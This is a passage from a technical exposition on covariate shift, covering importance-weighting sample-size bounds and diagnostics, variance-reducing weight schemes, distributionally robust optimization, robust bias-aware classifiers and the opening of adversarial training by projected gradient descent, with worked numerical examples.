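The guarantee from the effective sample size covers one fixed model, but training chooses among many. Cortes and colleagues bound the gap between a model's true target risk R(h) and its weighted training loss R̂(h), assuming known weights and a loss between 0 and 1. For a fixed model and weights no larger than M, the following holds with probability at least 1 − η:

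R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2M log(1/η)/(3n) + √(2 E_p[w²] log(1/η)/n).

The maximum weight is divided by n, whereas the mean squared weight appears under a square root, so the mean squared weight usually matters more in large samples. In the age-group example, with M = 5, 1,000 examples and η = 0.05, the true error exceeds the weighted error by at most 14 percentage points. Choosing among a finite number of models adds the logarithm of that number to log(1/η), so with 1,000 candidate models the margin rises to 27 points.

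They also prove a lower bound. Suppose the weights have a maximum M, the sample size n is at least M²/χ², and the family includes a model that is wrong on every input. Then there is a small but fixed probability that the weighted and true risks of some model differ by at least √(χ²/4n), which is 2 points in the age-group example. A better proof therefore cannot remove the variance of the weights from the guarantee in this setting.

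For weights without a maximum but with a finite mean square, the margin becomes

2^(5/4) × √E_p[w²] × [(k log(2en/k) + log(4/η)) / n]^(3/8),

where k is the pseudo-dimension, a measure of the complexity of the model family. The power 3/8 makes the guarantee improve more slowly than the usual power of 1/2. Halving the margin takes more than six times as much data instead of four. The constants are also large. With k = 10, n = 10,000 and η = 0.05, the margin is 41 percentage points without any shift and 67 points when δ has length 1. At length 2 it exceeds 100 points and so guarantees nothing. The bound is useful for showing that a finite mean square is enough for learning, but a practitioner should not use it to choose a sample size.

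### When the variance overstates the problem

Inputs that hardly ever occur in the target can make the variance of the weights huge. In the normal example, w(x)²p(x) is proportional to a normal density centred at 2δ. If δ has length 3, the mean squared weight therefore comes mostly from inputs around 6. The target is centred at 3, and only about one target input in 700 lies beyond 6. These inputs greatly increase the variance, but missing them barely changes the average of a loss between 0 and 1.

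Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, base the required sample size on typical target inputs instead of the variance. Let L be the KL divergence of the target from the source, which is also the mean log weight of a random target input. They prove that about e^L samples are necessary and sufficient when the log weight is usually close to L.

Correcting the shift requires at least about e^L source inputs because a smaller sample probably contains nothing like a typical target input. The source average of the weight is 1, so at most a fraction 1/a of source inputs can have a weight above a. A sample of n source inputs is therefore unlikely to contain any with a weight much larger than n, while typical target inputs have weights around e^L.

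Their theorem makes this precise. Let Y be a random target input, and let ‖ℓ‖ be the root-mean-square loss on the target. If n = e^(L+t) with t ≥ 0, the expected absolute error of the weighted average is at most

‖ℓ‖ × [e^(−t/4) + 2√Pr(log w(Y) > L + t/2)].

If n = e^(L−t) instead, the mean weight in the sample is likely to be well below its expected value of 1. For any c between 0 and 1, the probability that it reaches 1 − c is at most

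e^(−t/2) + Pr(log w(Y) ≤ L − t/2) / (1 − c).

One of their examples uses the number of heads in N coin tosses, with a fair coin for the source and a biased one for the target. If the biased coin lands heads 70% of the time and N = 100, e^L is about 3,700, while the mean squared weight is about 2.8 million. With 1,000 tosses, the two figures are about e^82 and e^148.

This does not contradict the lower bound from Cortes and colleagues, which applies only when the sample size is at least M²/χ². With 100 tosses, the largest weight M is 1.4^100, so the sample would need to be at least about 6 × 10²².

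The KL criterion gives only an order of magnitude. With 100 tosses, the log weight of a target draw has a standard deviation of 3.9, so a change of one standard deviation multiplies the weight by e^3.9, or about 50, and an accurate estimate may need far more than 3,700 samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the best error bounds. For a normal shift of 3 and a sample of 10,000, their upper bound on the error exceeds the root-mean-square loss.

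Sanz-Alonso and Wang show when the variance does give the right sample size. They consider a series of problems in which the target moves ever further from the source. If the standard deviation of the weight at a random target input stays below a fixed fraction of its mean throughout the series, the sample must grow at about the same rate as the mean squared weight. If it grows more slowly, the estimated average of some bounded quantity will be badly wrong. This condition is stricter than concentration of the log weight. For the normal shift, it fails once |δ| reaches about 0.83 (|δ|² = ln 2). Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, applied both criteria to the simulation of rare events and found that the required sample size grew at the same rate under each.

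As a rough guide for planning, a sample smaller than exp(KL) is very unlikely to be adequate, while one 100 times the mean squared weight is enough to estimate an error rate to within about 10 percentage points. When the mean of a normal distribution shifts by 3 standard deviations, these sizes are about 90 and 810,000. Whether a sample between them is adequate depends on how widely the log weights vary and whether the rarest target inputs matter. The lower figure alone rules out many applications. Rhodes and colleagues found that ordinary ratio estimation often failed at 20 nats, where exp(KL) is about 485 million, so even with perfect weights the labelled sample would rarely be large enough.

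### Diagnostics from the sample

In practice, the KL divergence and mean squared weight must be estimated, and estimates from the source sample tend to be too low. For a normal shift of 3 and a sample of 10,000, the true value of n/E_p[w²] is 1.2, but the effective size calculated from a typical sample would be a few dozen. Such a sample contains none of the inputs with the largest weights, so it understates how much the weights vary. The sample formula also cannot give a value below 1.

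Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the usual variance estimate of an unrescaled weighted average can be small even when the sample is too small for the problem. For any tolerance ε, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance falls below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε, and this size is the same for every source and target, however difficult the problem. The proof allows very large sample sizes, about 10^303 for ε = 0.1, but the failure also occurs in realistic samples. In the example with 100 coin tosses, the estimated standard deviation made the results look more accurate than they were in samples of up to a million. Chatterjee and Diaconis suspect that estimates of the KL divergence have the same weakness. They have no proof that it affects diagnostics based on rescaled weights, such as the effective sample size, but consider it possible.

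They propose using instead the expected value, over repeated samples, of the largest weight's share of the total, and they suggest a threshold such as 0.01. Someone running a simulation can estimate this expectation by drawing new samples, but a practitioner with one source sample usually has only one observed share. A small expected share is necessary for accuracy, but it is sufficient only under further conditions. In their counterexample, the source is uniform over many points, and the target puts half its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly over the others. A sample that misses this point has equal weights and passes the test, although it represents only half of the target.

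The age-group example has the same problem when old people are very rare in the source. The table compares three samples of 1,000, using the true weights without rescaling.

| Old people in the source | Old people in the sample | Mean weight | Largest share | Effective size in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 1.0 | 0.5% | 360 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.0 | 50% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

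The last sample is the worst of the three, even though its effective size is perfect and its largest share is the lowest. It contains no old people, which has a 37% chance of happening in a sample of 1,000 from this source. As in the earlier case of a source without old people, only the mean weight reveals the problem. A practitioner should check the mean weight before rescaling, then look at the largest share and the effective size. A bad value on any of these is strong evidence of trouble, but good values on all three are weaker evidence of safety.

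### Accepting some bias

Several remedies reduce the variance by making the weights more even, but they replace the true target with a distribution between the source and the target. The table shows the effect for 1,000 people in the age-group example, where the true target error is 11%. All weights are rescaled to average 1.

| Weights | Old weight ÷ young weight | Old people's share after weighting | Expected error estimate | Effective size |
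|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% | 3.8% | 1,000 |
| Square root of w | 3 | 25% | 6.5% | 800 |
| w capped at 2 | 3.6 | 29% | 7.1% | 723 |
| Relative ratio, α = 0.1 | 6.1 | 41% | 9.3% | 491 |
| Full w | 9 | 50% | 11% | 360 |

Making the weights more even helps only when the reduction in variance outweighs the added bias. With 1,000 examples, the root-mean-square error of the risk estimate is about 2.1 percentage points with full weights and 2.4 with the relative ratio. With 100 examples, the relative ratio has the smaller error, about 5.7 points compared with 6.5 for full weights. The best compromise therefore moves towards the full weights as the sample grows.

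Flattening replaces w with w^λ, where λ is between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). For the shifted normal distributions, w^λ is proportional to the correct weight for a target shifted by λδ. Setting λ = ½ therefore weights the training sample to represent a population halfway between the source and the target. For a shift of 2, this raises the effective size of a sample of 10,000 from 183 to 3,679.

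The bias that flattening adds to the trained model can be modest. In the earlier example of fitting a straight line to y = x², the target error was 0.49 without weights and 0.19 with full weights. With λ = ½, the error is 0.25, which is 80% of the improvement, and the effective sample size rises from 40% of the actual size to 76%. If the model family contains the true relation and the source covers the inputs, flattening adds no bias that persists as the sample grows.

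**Relative ratios.** The relative ratio that Liu, Fan and colleagues used as a step in estimating w can also serve as the weight itself. If the target makes up a share α of the mixture, the ratio is

q / (αq + (1 − α)p) = w / (αw + 1 − α).

The ratio cannot exceed 1/α, so α = 0.1 limits the weights to 10. Small weights change little, while large ones level off. With α = ½, the weighted source sample represents the shared distribution S that Cai and colleagues used to split a performance drop, so inputs that are common in the target but rare in the source get too little weight. Converting the ratio back to w would remove this bias but restore the large weights.

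Clipping replaces every weight above a limit θ with θ. If the inputs are normally distributed and their mean shifts by 2 standard deviations, a limit of 20 raises the effective size of a sample of 10,000 from 183 to about 1,090. But the clipped weights leave out 18% of the target's probability, all of it on the side furthest from the source.

Cortes and colleagues doubt that clipping is generally a good remedy. In their experiment with the ratio of 0.75, clipping made no difference until they capped the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made performance worse. They expect clipping to help less when the large weights are accurate than when they come from estimation errors.

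They suggest choosing substitute weights u(x) that minimize

E_p[|w − u|] + γ √E_p[u²].

The first term limits the bias, the second limits the variance, and γ sets the balance between them. Their version sorts the examples by weight, divides them into groups, and gives every example in a group the group's average weight. The number of groups can range from one, which is equivalent to unweighted training, to one per example, which is equivalent to full weighting. When they chose the number of groups by cross-validation, the error fell faster than with full weighting. Unlike clipping, this method preserves each group's total weight.

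Reinforcement learning of language models has the same limit. Training often reuses responses from an earlier policy (the rule by which the model chooses its outputs) and weights them by the ratio of their probability under the current policy to that under the earlier one. These ratios multiply over the tokens (words or parts of words) in a response. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the ratio for the whole response is about 21,000. Metelli and colleagues describe Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used training method, as truncating the weights to discourage large changes in the policy. For language models, PPO typically clips the ratio for each token near 1. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a 2025 method from Alibaba's Qwen team, instead clips the geometric mean of the token ratios in a response, which is 1.01 in this example. The mathematics is the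 same as for covariate shift, but the trainer controls how far the policy moves and can generate new data.

### Averaging over different strengths

Choosing a single λ is difficult, because the best value depends on the noise in the labels, the size of the shift and how far the model family is from the truth. Shimodaira proposed an information criterion for this choice, and importance-weighted cross-validation is another option. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, average over many values instead:

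1. Estimate the density ratio, for example with KLIEP.
2. Fit a linear model for each λ on a grid, such as 0, 0.1, …, 1.
3. Give each model a non-negative share, with the shares adding up to 1, and average the models' coefficients.
4. Choose the shares that minimize the squared distance between the averaged predictions and the fully weighted model's predictions on the target inputs, plus a penalty for variance.

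Step 4 uses the fully weighted model as the benchmark because it is approximately unbiased in large samples. If the linear model is misspecified, the average's error in excess of the noise approaches that of the best possible set of shares. If the model is correct, a penalty that grows with the sample size moves the shares towards the unweighted fit. These results require the weights to have an upper bound and cover only linear models with a fixed number of inputs and squared loss.

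Zhang and colleagues tested the method on US birth records, training on 50 to 200 births from 2016 and predicting birth weight in 2024. At every sample size, averaging with the growing penalty had the lowest mean error, and full weighting did worse than no weighting. Clipping the weights at their 90th percentile barely improved on full weighting. But the differences were tiny. With 200 training examples, the averaged model's mean squared error was only about 0.0004 square kilograms lower than the unweighted model's. The experiment is better evidence that full weighting can increase error in small samples than that averaging brings a useful gain.

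### Removing inputs that do not affect the label

Calculating the weights from fewer inputs also reduces the variance. Suppose that 40 independent inputs each shift by half a standard deviation, but only four of them affect the label. Weighting on all 40 reduces 10,000 examples to an effective size below 1. Weighting on the four gives an effective size of 3,679, and a model that uses only those four inputs needs no further correction. Maia Polo and Vicente therefore recommend reducing the number of inputs before weighting.

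Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, extend this to features that a neural network learns. Their method has three stages:

1. Train a network on labelled source examples to compress the inputs into a few features that retain the information about the label.
2. Train a classifier to tell source from target using these features, and convert its output into weights.
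3. Fit the final model on the features with these weights.

If x denotes the original input and u its features, the new weight at u is the average of w(x), under the source distribution, over all inputs with those features. Averaging never increases the mean squared weight. The method uses the weights to correct any remaining difference between the source and target feature distributions, whereas a domain-adversarial network forces the two distributions to match.

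Using fewer dimensions also improves the theoretical rate of learning. Jiao and colleagues show that, under their conditions, the bound on the excess risk falls roughly as n^(−β/(2β + d)), where d is the number of dimensions used for weighting and prediction, and β measures the smoothness of the functions to be learned. With β = 2, halving the bound takes about 4 million times as much data in 40 dimensions, but 16 times as much in four. On six synthetic and real data sets, their method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants they compared.

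This approach avoids bias only if the features are sufficient, meaning that the original inputs provide no further information about the label once the features are known. If the network discards a relevant input whose distribution has changed, the omitted-variable failure returns, and collecting more examples of the same kind does not remove it. The risk is greatest when an input matters only in parts of the target distribution with few source examples, because the network learns what to keep from source labels.

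## Guarding against an unknown reweighting of the inputs

Importance weighting needs a sample of target inputs, but a developer may have to release a model before knowing where people will use it. Distributionally robust optimization replaces the single target with an uncertainty set, a collection of targets that the developer considers possible. It then chooses the model whose worst expected loss over that set is lowest:

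min over h of max over q in the set of E_q[ℓ(h(x), y)].

The maximization is usually described as an imaginary adversary who sees the model and picks the most damaging target. With no limit, the adversary would put all the probability on the model's worst example. Most methods therefore allow only targets within a maximum distance of the source, called the radius. The sets in this section contain only reweightings of inputs that the source can already produce. The next section covers Wasserstein balls, which also let inputs move to new values.

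### The worst case in a chi-square ball

Suppose the set contains every reweighting of the source examples whose chi-square divergence from the source is at most ρ. The adversary then maximizes E_p[wℓ] over weights w ≥ 0 with E_p[w] = 1 and E_p[(w − 1)²] ≤ ρ. Let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the loss under the source.

1. Write w = 1 + u. Since u has mean zero, E_p[wℓ] = μ + E_p[u(ℓ − μ)].
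2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term is at most √E_p[u²] × σ, and so at most √(ρσ²).
3. The adversary reaches this limit by making u proportional to ℓ − μ, which gives w = 1 + √ρ(ℓ − μ)/σ.

The worst-case loss is therefore the mean loss plus √(ρ × variance). This holds as long as none of the weights in step 3 is negative. At larger radii, the adversary gives zero weight to the examples with the lowest losses, and the worst case grows more slowly than the formula. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, give a formula for Rényi divergences that covers both cases. For the chi-square ball it becomes

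min over η of √(1 + ρ) × √E_p[(ℓ − η)₊²] + η,

where (·)₊ replaces negative values with zero. Examples with a loss below the best η get no weight.

For a classifier with a 5% error rate, the loss is 0 or 1 and its variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The last column of the table gives how far the mean of one normally distributed input would have to shift to produce the same chi-square divergence.

| Radius ρ | Weight on errors | Weight on correct predictions | Worst-case error | Equivalent mean shift (standard deviations) |
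|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.93 | 12% | 0.31 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 0.77 | 27% | 0.83 |
| 5 | 10.7 | 0.49 | 54% | 1.34 |
| 19 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 1.73 |

At a radius of 19, the adversary puts all the weight on the errors, so the bound tells us nothing about this classifier if the set is wide enough to include a mean shift of 1.73 standard deviations in a single input. A lower error rate helps only a little. With an error rate of e, the worst case reaches 100% at ρ = (1 − e)/e, which for a 1% error rate is a radius of 99, or a mean shift of 2.15 standard deviations. A shift of half a standard deviation in each of 20 inputs has a chi-square divergence of about 147, which exceeds both radii.

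The radius limits the size of the shift but not its direction. The worst-case reweighting puts as much weight as the radius allows on inputs where the model's error is high, but there is no particular reason to expect a real change in the inputs to do the same. The bound is informative only when the radius is small enough that even the most damaging shift does limited harm.

For the 0-1 loss, robust training may not change which classifier is chosen. The worst-case error is e + √(ρe(1 − e)), which depends only on the ordinary error rate e and rises with e until the worst-case error reaches 100%. The classifier with the lowest ordinary error therefore also has the lowest worst-case error. Hu and colleagues established this in 2018 for a broad family of divergences. Duchi and colleagues describe the result as a degenerate solution that gives more weight to every misclassified example. With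 a graded loss, such as squared error, two models can have the same mean loss but different variances, so robust and ordinary training can choose different models.

### Worst-case subpopulations

The adversary in the chi-square example reweights pairs of inputs and labels, so it can give a patient more weight because that patient's outcome was unexpected. Under the covariate-shift assumption, the adversary must give the same weight to all examples with the same input. It can then exploit only the conditional risk r(x), the model's expected loss at input x, so r(x) replaces ℓ in the formulas above.

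In the age-group example, the target has a chi-square divergence of 1.78 from the source, and the model's error is 3.8% on the source and 11% on the target. If the adversary can reweight individual examples up to that divergence, the worst-case error is 29%. If it can reweight only the inputs, the relevant variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.20 − 0.02)² = 0.0029, and the worst-case error is 11%. This equals the target error because, with only two groups, the target is the most damaging reweighting at that divergence.

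Duchi and colleagues define their set by the size of a hidden subpopulation instead of a radius. They assume that the source is a mixture in which the target makes up a share of at least α₀, with α₀ chosen in advance. This is the same as requiring that no weight exceed 1/α₀. The worst-case loss is then the average conditional risk over the worst α₀ of the source inputs, or

min over η of (1/α₀) E_p[(r(x) − η)₊] + η.

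Financial risk managers call this quantity conditional value at risk. In the age-group example, a share of 20% gives 11% again, because the worst fifth of the source consists of the old people and an equal number of young people. A share of 10% gives 20%, the error rate on old people. Reweighting individual examples would instead give 19% and 38%, respectively.

Duchi and colleagues illustrate the difference by fitting a line through the origin. In 85% of the examples, x lies between 0 and 1 and y is x plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the other 15%, x lies between −1 and 0 and y is exactly −x. Ordinary training gives a slope of 1, with a mean absolute error of 0.80 on the majority and 1 on the minority. An adversary who reweights individual examples mostly picks majority examples with large noise, which no line can predict. Training against this adversary therefore overestimates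 the worst case and does little to reduce error on the minority. An adversary who reweights by conditional risk picks out the minority, and training against it gives a slope near 0, which works for both groups.

The difficulty is that r(x) is unknown, since most data sets have one label per input. If annotators can label each of n inputs m times, the estimate of the worst-case loss has an error of at most a constant times

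(M/α₀) √((1 + log(1/δ)) / min(m, n)),

with probability at least 1 − δ, where M is the largest possible loss. Reducing the share from 15% to 5% triples this bound, so the same precision takes nine times as many inputs and nine times as many labels for each.

When each input has only one label, Duchi and colleagues assume that r(x) changes gradually with x, and they let the adversary use only weights that also vary smoothly. This prevents the adversary from singling out one noisy example among similar ones. But the guarantee improves very slowly with more data when there are many input variables. With d variables, the best rate they prove is n^(−1/(d+1)), so with ten variables, halving the error term takes about 2,000 times as much data. They suspect that the bound is too pessimistic, because their method achieved low worst-case losses in experiments with many input variables.

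They compared three ways of restricting the adversary on simulated data like the line example. When they trained for and tested on the worst 15%, two of the three did well as the sample grew. When they tested on the worst 5% instead, only one still gave reasonable results, and they adopted it. They also report good performance on unseen subpopulations in tasks about word similarity, wine quality and reoffending, but warn that in the reoffending task, unmeasured variables such as income may change the relation between inputs and label. They offer an extension that allows for limited change of this kind, with a looser guarantee.

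A minimum share also limits how far the target can move. If no weight exceeds 1/α₀, neither does the mean squared weight, so with a share of 15% the effective sample size is at least 15% of the actual one. The guarantee therefore covers only targets that importance weighting could have handled with a known target and a reasonably large sample. It excludes any shift in the mean of a normal distribution, however small, because the weights then have no maximum.

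### Robust training over known groups

A large radius becomes more useful if the adversary has fewer directions to choose from. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) studies mean estimation and linear regression on data that mix several subpopulations, each with its own simple model. As the radius grows, the robust solution moves from the best average fit towards the one with the lowest loss on the worst subpopulation. If the developer knows which group each training example belongs to, it is possible to aim for that solution directly:

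min over h of max over groups g of E_p[ℓ | g].

In 2020, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues developed a version for neural networks called group distributionally robust optimization. During training, it raises the weight of the groups with the highest current loss. If the distribution within each group stays the same, the loss on any mixture of groups is at most the loss on the worst group. This bound therefore holds even if a group that makes up 0.1% of the source makes up all of the target, a chi-square divergence of 999.

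The earlier problem of fitting a straight line to y = x² at x = 0, 1 and 2 shows the benefit when each value of x is treated as a group. The unweighted line has a squared error of about 0.9 at x = 2, and the line weighted for the target has a similar error at x = 0. The robust line, y = 2x − 0.5, misses every point by 0.5, so its mean squared error is 0.25 under any mixture of the points. The weighted line has a lower mean squared error, 0.19, on the target it was fitted for, but fitting the robust line requires no knowledge of the target.

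This guarantee depends on having the right groups and enough examples of each. If the groups are young and old people but the target contains mainly very old people, the distribution within a group has changed and the guarantee no longer applies. A very rare group may also have too few examples to measure its loss reliably. The effect of the weights also fades in large networks trained with this method, and Sagawa and colleagues needed strong penalties or early stopping to improve accuracy on the worst group.

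### Small shifts with a known form

The method in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) evaluates a finished model and does not train one. The developer specifies which shifts are plausible by naming the variables whose distribution might change and describing the change with a few parameters δ, where δ = 0 is the source distribution. In the paper's main example, a model predicts disease partly from whether a doctor has ordered a laboratory test. The log-odds of ordering a test might change by one amount for healthy patients and another for sick ones. This shift can also change the relation between the model's inputs and the disease, so the method is not limited to covariate shift.

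Importance weighting can estimate the loss for any given δ, but the estimate may have a very high variance, and finding the worst δ is a hard optimization problem. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss near the source by a quadratic function:

E_δ[ℓ] ≈ E_p[ℓ] + δᵀg + ½δᵀHδ.

Here the vector g and the matrix H come from covariances between the loss and the shifting variables in the source data. If a normal input x with mean m and standard deviation s shifts by δ standard deviations, then g = cov(ℓ, x)/s and H = cov(ℓ, (x − m)²)/s². This method needs no density ratio, and standard algorithms can quickly find the δ of length at most λ that maximizes the quadratic.

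The approximation is reliable only for small shifts. Suppose x has a standard normal distribution in the source and the model is wrong exactly when x is above 2.

| Mean shift (standard deviations) | True error | Quadratic approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 13.1% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 34.7% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 67.1% |

If the model were wrong only above 4, a source sample of 10,000 would have a 73% chance of containing no errors. Every estimated covariance would then be zero, and the method would predict no errors after any shift, although the true error after a shift of 3 would be 15.9%. The error bound that Thams and colleagues prove reflects this weakness, since it grows with the square of the shift and with how much the covariances change over the course of the shift.

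They tested the method on a network that predicts gender from photographs of faces. An image generator produced the photographs, so they could simulate any shift and measure its true effect. The shift had 31 parameters, which set the frequency of attributes such as baldness and lipstick in different groups. With λ = 2, the quadratic method found shifts that reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. Searching with importance-weighted estimates found shifts that reduced it only to 88.9%, and took 2.14 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for the quadratic method.

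The importance-weighted search also underestimated accuracy under the shifts it found. Its estimates averaged 82.1%, about 7 points too low. Thams and colleagues suggest that the search tends to select shifts for which the estimate is noisy and happens to be low. The quadratic method's estimate for its own shifts was 86.3%, about 1 point too low. With λ = 8, the shifts it found reduced accuracy by an average of 23 points.

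### Choosing the radius

Labelled source data cannot show how large the radius should be. The worst-case loss never falls as the radius grows, and validation on the source favours models trained for the source. The developer therefore needs some information about how the target could differ from the source.

The developer can set the minimum share to that of the smallest subpopulation the model has to serve. Users of Singh and colleagues' 2025 tests for harmful shifts have to make a similar choice. But a share that sounds moderate can allow implausible targets. In a simple version of the laboratory example, Thams and colleagues show that a set of subpopulations with a 20% share includes a policy of testing every healthy patient and no sick ones. They recommend examining the worst shift and tightening the limits if it could not happen. The developer should base these limits on knowledge of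 the application, since tightening them until the result looks acceptable would defeat the purpose.

If the developer has inputs from several earlier sites or years, the divergences between them can also suggest a radius for a similar new site, much as Jin and colleagues used observed changes to bound unobserved ones. Such a radius does not protect against a target unlike anything in the past.

When the target is known but the weights are estimated, the radius can come from the estimation error. Du and Wu (2021), in *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias*, estimate the probability that each kind of person entered the training sample. They then train against the worst selection probabilities within ε of the estimates. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the errors are at most

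ε = √((ln(2m) + ln(1/δ)) / (p₀N)),

where m is the number of distinct inputs in the training sample, N is the number of people in the unlabelled data and p₀ is the probability of the rarest input.

The earlier survey reached 18% of young people and 2% of old people in a population with equal numbers of each. With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 3 percentage points, so the selection probability for old people could be anywhere from 0 to 5%, and their weight has no upper limit. With N = 1,000,000, ε is 0.3 points and their weight lies between 4.4 and 5.9. The radius therefore has to be large for the rarest groups unless there are very many unlabelled inputs. Du and Wu also offer a version that needs no target data, but it assumes that people fall into clusters, that everyone in a cluster has the same selection probability, and that these probabilities do not vary too much.

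### When the adversary chooses the labels

If the target inputs are known, the remaining uncertainty is about their labels, especially where the source has few examples. In *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (2014), Liu and Ziebart proposed the robust bias-aware classifier, which guards against the worst labels instead of the worst inputs. The adversary chooses p(y | x) to maximize the classifier's log loss on the target inputs. Its choice has to reproduce the averages of certain functions f(x, y), called features, from the labelled source data, such as the average of each input among positive examples.

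The best response is the most uncertain set of predictions on the target that still matches the source averages. For two classes, the log-odds of the prediction are

(p(x)/q(x)) × θ · [f(x, 1) − f(x, 0)],

where θ is a vector of fitted parameters. This resembles logistic regression, except that the ratio p/q, the inverse of the importance weight, scales the log-odds. If the unscaled log-odds are 3, the classifier is 95% confident at a ratio of 1, 57% confident at 0.1 and 51% confident at 0.01. Where the source has no examples, the ratio is zero and the classifier gives each label the same probability, so the method does not need the support condition. When a normal distribution shifts by 3 standard deviations, the ratio at the centre of the target is about 0.011. Far from the source, then, the classifier returns ignorance.

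Liu and Ziebart justify this caution on the grounds that labels in sparse regions could take either value with almost no effect on the source averages. Ordinary and importance-weighted logistic regression make confident predictions in these regions because of the form of the model, despite little evidence from the data there. Importance weighting is a special case of the robust method in which the developer assumes that the reweighted source averages hold in the target. Fitting θ does not require large weights, because the gradient of the target log loss depends only on the difference between the observed and predicted source averages.

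They compared the methods on four classification tasks, with 50 randomly biased source samples for each. They measured log loss in bits, so giving each label a probability of one half scores 1. The robust classifier's loss was significantly below 1 on all four tasks. Logistic regression, with or without importance weights, had a loss significantly above 1 on the tasks about mushrooms, cars and noughts and crosses. On the fourth, about nursery school applications, both versions of logistic regression had a lower loss than the robust classifier, because the pattern in the source extended to the target and the robust method's caution raised its loss.

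*Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (Liu and Ziebart, 2017) extended the method to other losses, including the 0-1 loss. On four data sets, the 0-1 version was 1 to 8 percentage points more accurate than an importance-weighted support vector machine. But an adversarial classifier that ignored the shift was also more accurate than the support vector machine on two of the data sets, and equally accurate on a third. Accounting for the shift improved the adversarial classifier's accuracy by 1 to 5 points.

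### Is the method too cautious?

The 2017 paper acknowledges that the original method can be too conservative, particularly with many inputs. If 40 independent normal inputs each shift by half a standard deviation, the ratio p/q at the centre of the target distribution is 0.0067. Multiplying log-odds of 3 by this ratio gives a confidence of only 50.5%, even if just one of the 40 inputs affects the label.

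One remedy is to match more features, which gives the adversary less freedom. For example, if the features include the proportion of positive labels in each age group, the adversary must reproduce those proportions, and the classifier predicts them exactly, however rare old people are in the source. Liu, Fathony and Ziebart (2017), in *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift*, use kernels to match a very large number of features. They prove that with a sufficiently rich kernel, accurate density ratios and a source that covers the target, the classifier approaches the best possible accuracy as the sample grows.

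The table compares their method with kernel logistic regression trained with importance weights. The column for equal probabilities shows the log loss, in bits, of giving every class the same probability.

| Task | Equal probabilities | Robust log loss | Weighted log loss | Robust accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 2.00 | 1.92 | 87.69 | 38% | 33% |
| Image segments | 2.81 | 2.53 | 83.75 | 71% | 37% |
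| Satellite images | 2.81 | 2.44 | 111.57 | 33% | 28% |
| Abalone | 1.58 | 1.58 | 6.91 | 46% | 42% |
| Digits, 3 or 8 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 88% | 86% |
| Digits, 7 or 9 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 87% | 86% |

On the first four tasks, the robust method has a much lower log loss mainly because it avoids confident mistakes. Its predictions for vehicles and abalone were hardly more informative than equal probabilities. The accuracy gain on image segments is also largely due to weighting performing badly, since unweighted kernel logistic regression reached 70%. The robust predictions were both cautious and informative only on the digits, where the shift was added noise.

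The other remedy is to assume that the relation between the label and certain inputs also holds in the target. Liu and Ziebart call such a group of inputs a feature view. The classifier scales each chosen view's contribution by the density ratio for that view alone. In the example with 40 inputs, the ratio for a single input at the centre of the target is 0.88, so log-odds of 3 from that input give a confidence of 93% instead of 50.5%.

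Liu and Ziebart tested feature views on documents represented in two languages, with one language changing between training and use. When German replaced English and French stayed the same, the log loss was 1.88 with feature views, 2.44 with the original robust method and 10.39 with importance weighting. Assigning equal probabilities to the six categories would score 2.58. The views clearly added information, and the French text was a natural choice because it was available in both settings. The gain depends on choosing the right views. Liu and Ziebart chose those whose input distributions had changed least, but a small change in inputs does not show that a view's relation to the label extends to regions without source examples.

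The robust method also depends on an accurate density ratio, which is hard to estimate under a large shift. If the source averages and ratios are exact, its expected log loss on the target cannot exceed that of predicting equal probabilities, however large the shift. Yet on a spam-filtering task with estimated ratios, the original robust classifier had a log loss of 1.80 bits, compared with 1 bit for equal probabilities, 0.97 for importance weighting and 0.85 for the robust version with feature views. If the estimated p/q is too high in some region, the classifier is too confident there.

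## Training against small perturbations of each input

Adversarial training lets the adversary move inputs, whereas chi-square balls and minimum group shares only let it reweight inputs that the source already produces. The method shifts each training input a short distance in the direction that most raises the model's loss, then trains the model on the shifted input with its original label. The model can therefore learn to handle inputs that never occur in the source, provided they lie close to ones that do.

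### The perturbation ball and the search inside it

The developer first chooses a radius ε, which limits the size of the change δ to each input. In an image, each coordinate of the input is the brightness of one colour in one pixel, and the usual measure of size is the largest change to any coordinate, written ‖δ‖_∞. Brightness has 256 levels, so a radius of 8/255 lets every coordinate change by up to eight levels. The main alternative is the Euclidean length, ‖δ‖₂.

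Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the training objective for any such set of changes:

min over h of E_p[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(h(x + δ), y) ].

No formula gives the most damaging δ for a neural network, so they search for it by projected gradient descent (PGD), which here climbs the loss. For each training example, the procedure is as follows:

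1. Start at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and move every coordinate by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Bring any coordinate that has left the ball back to its edge.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, then update the model's parameters using the perturbed input.

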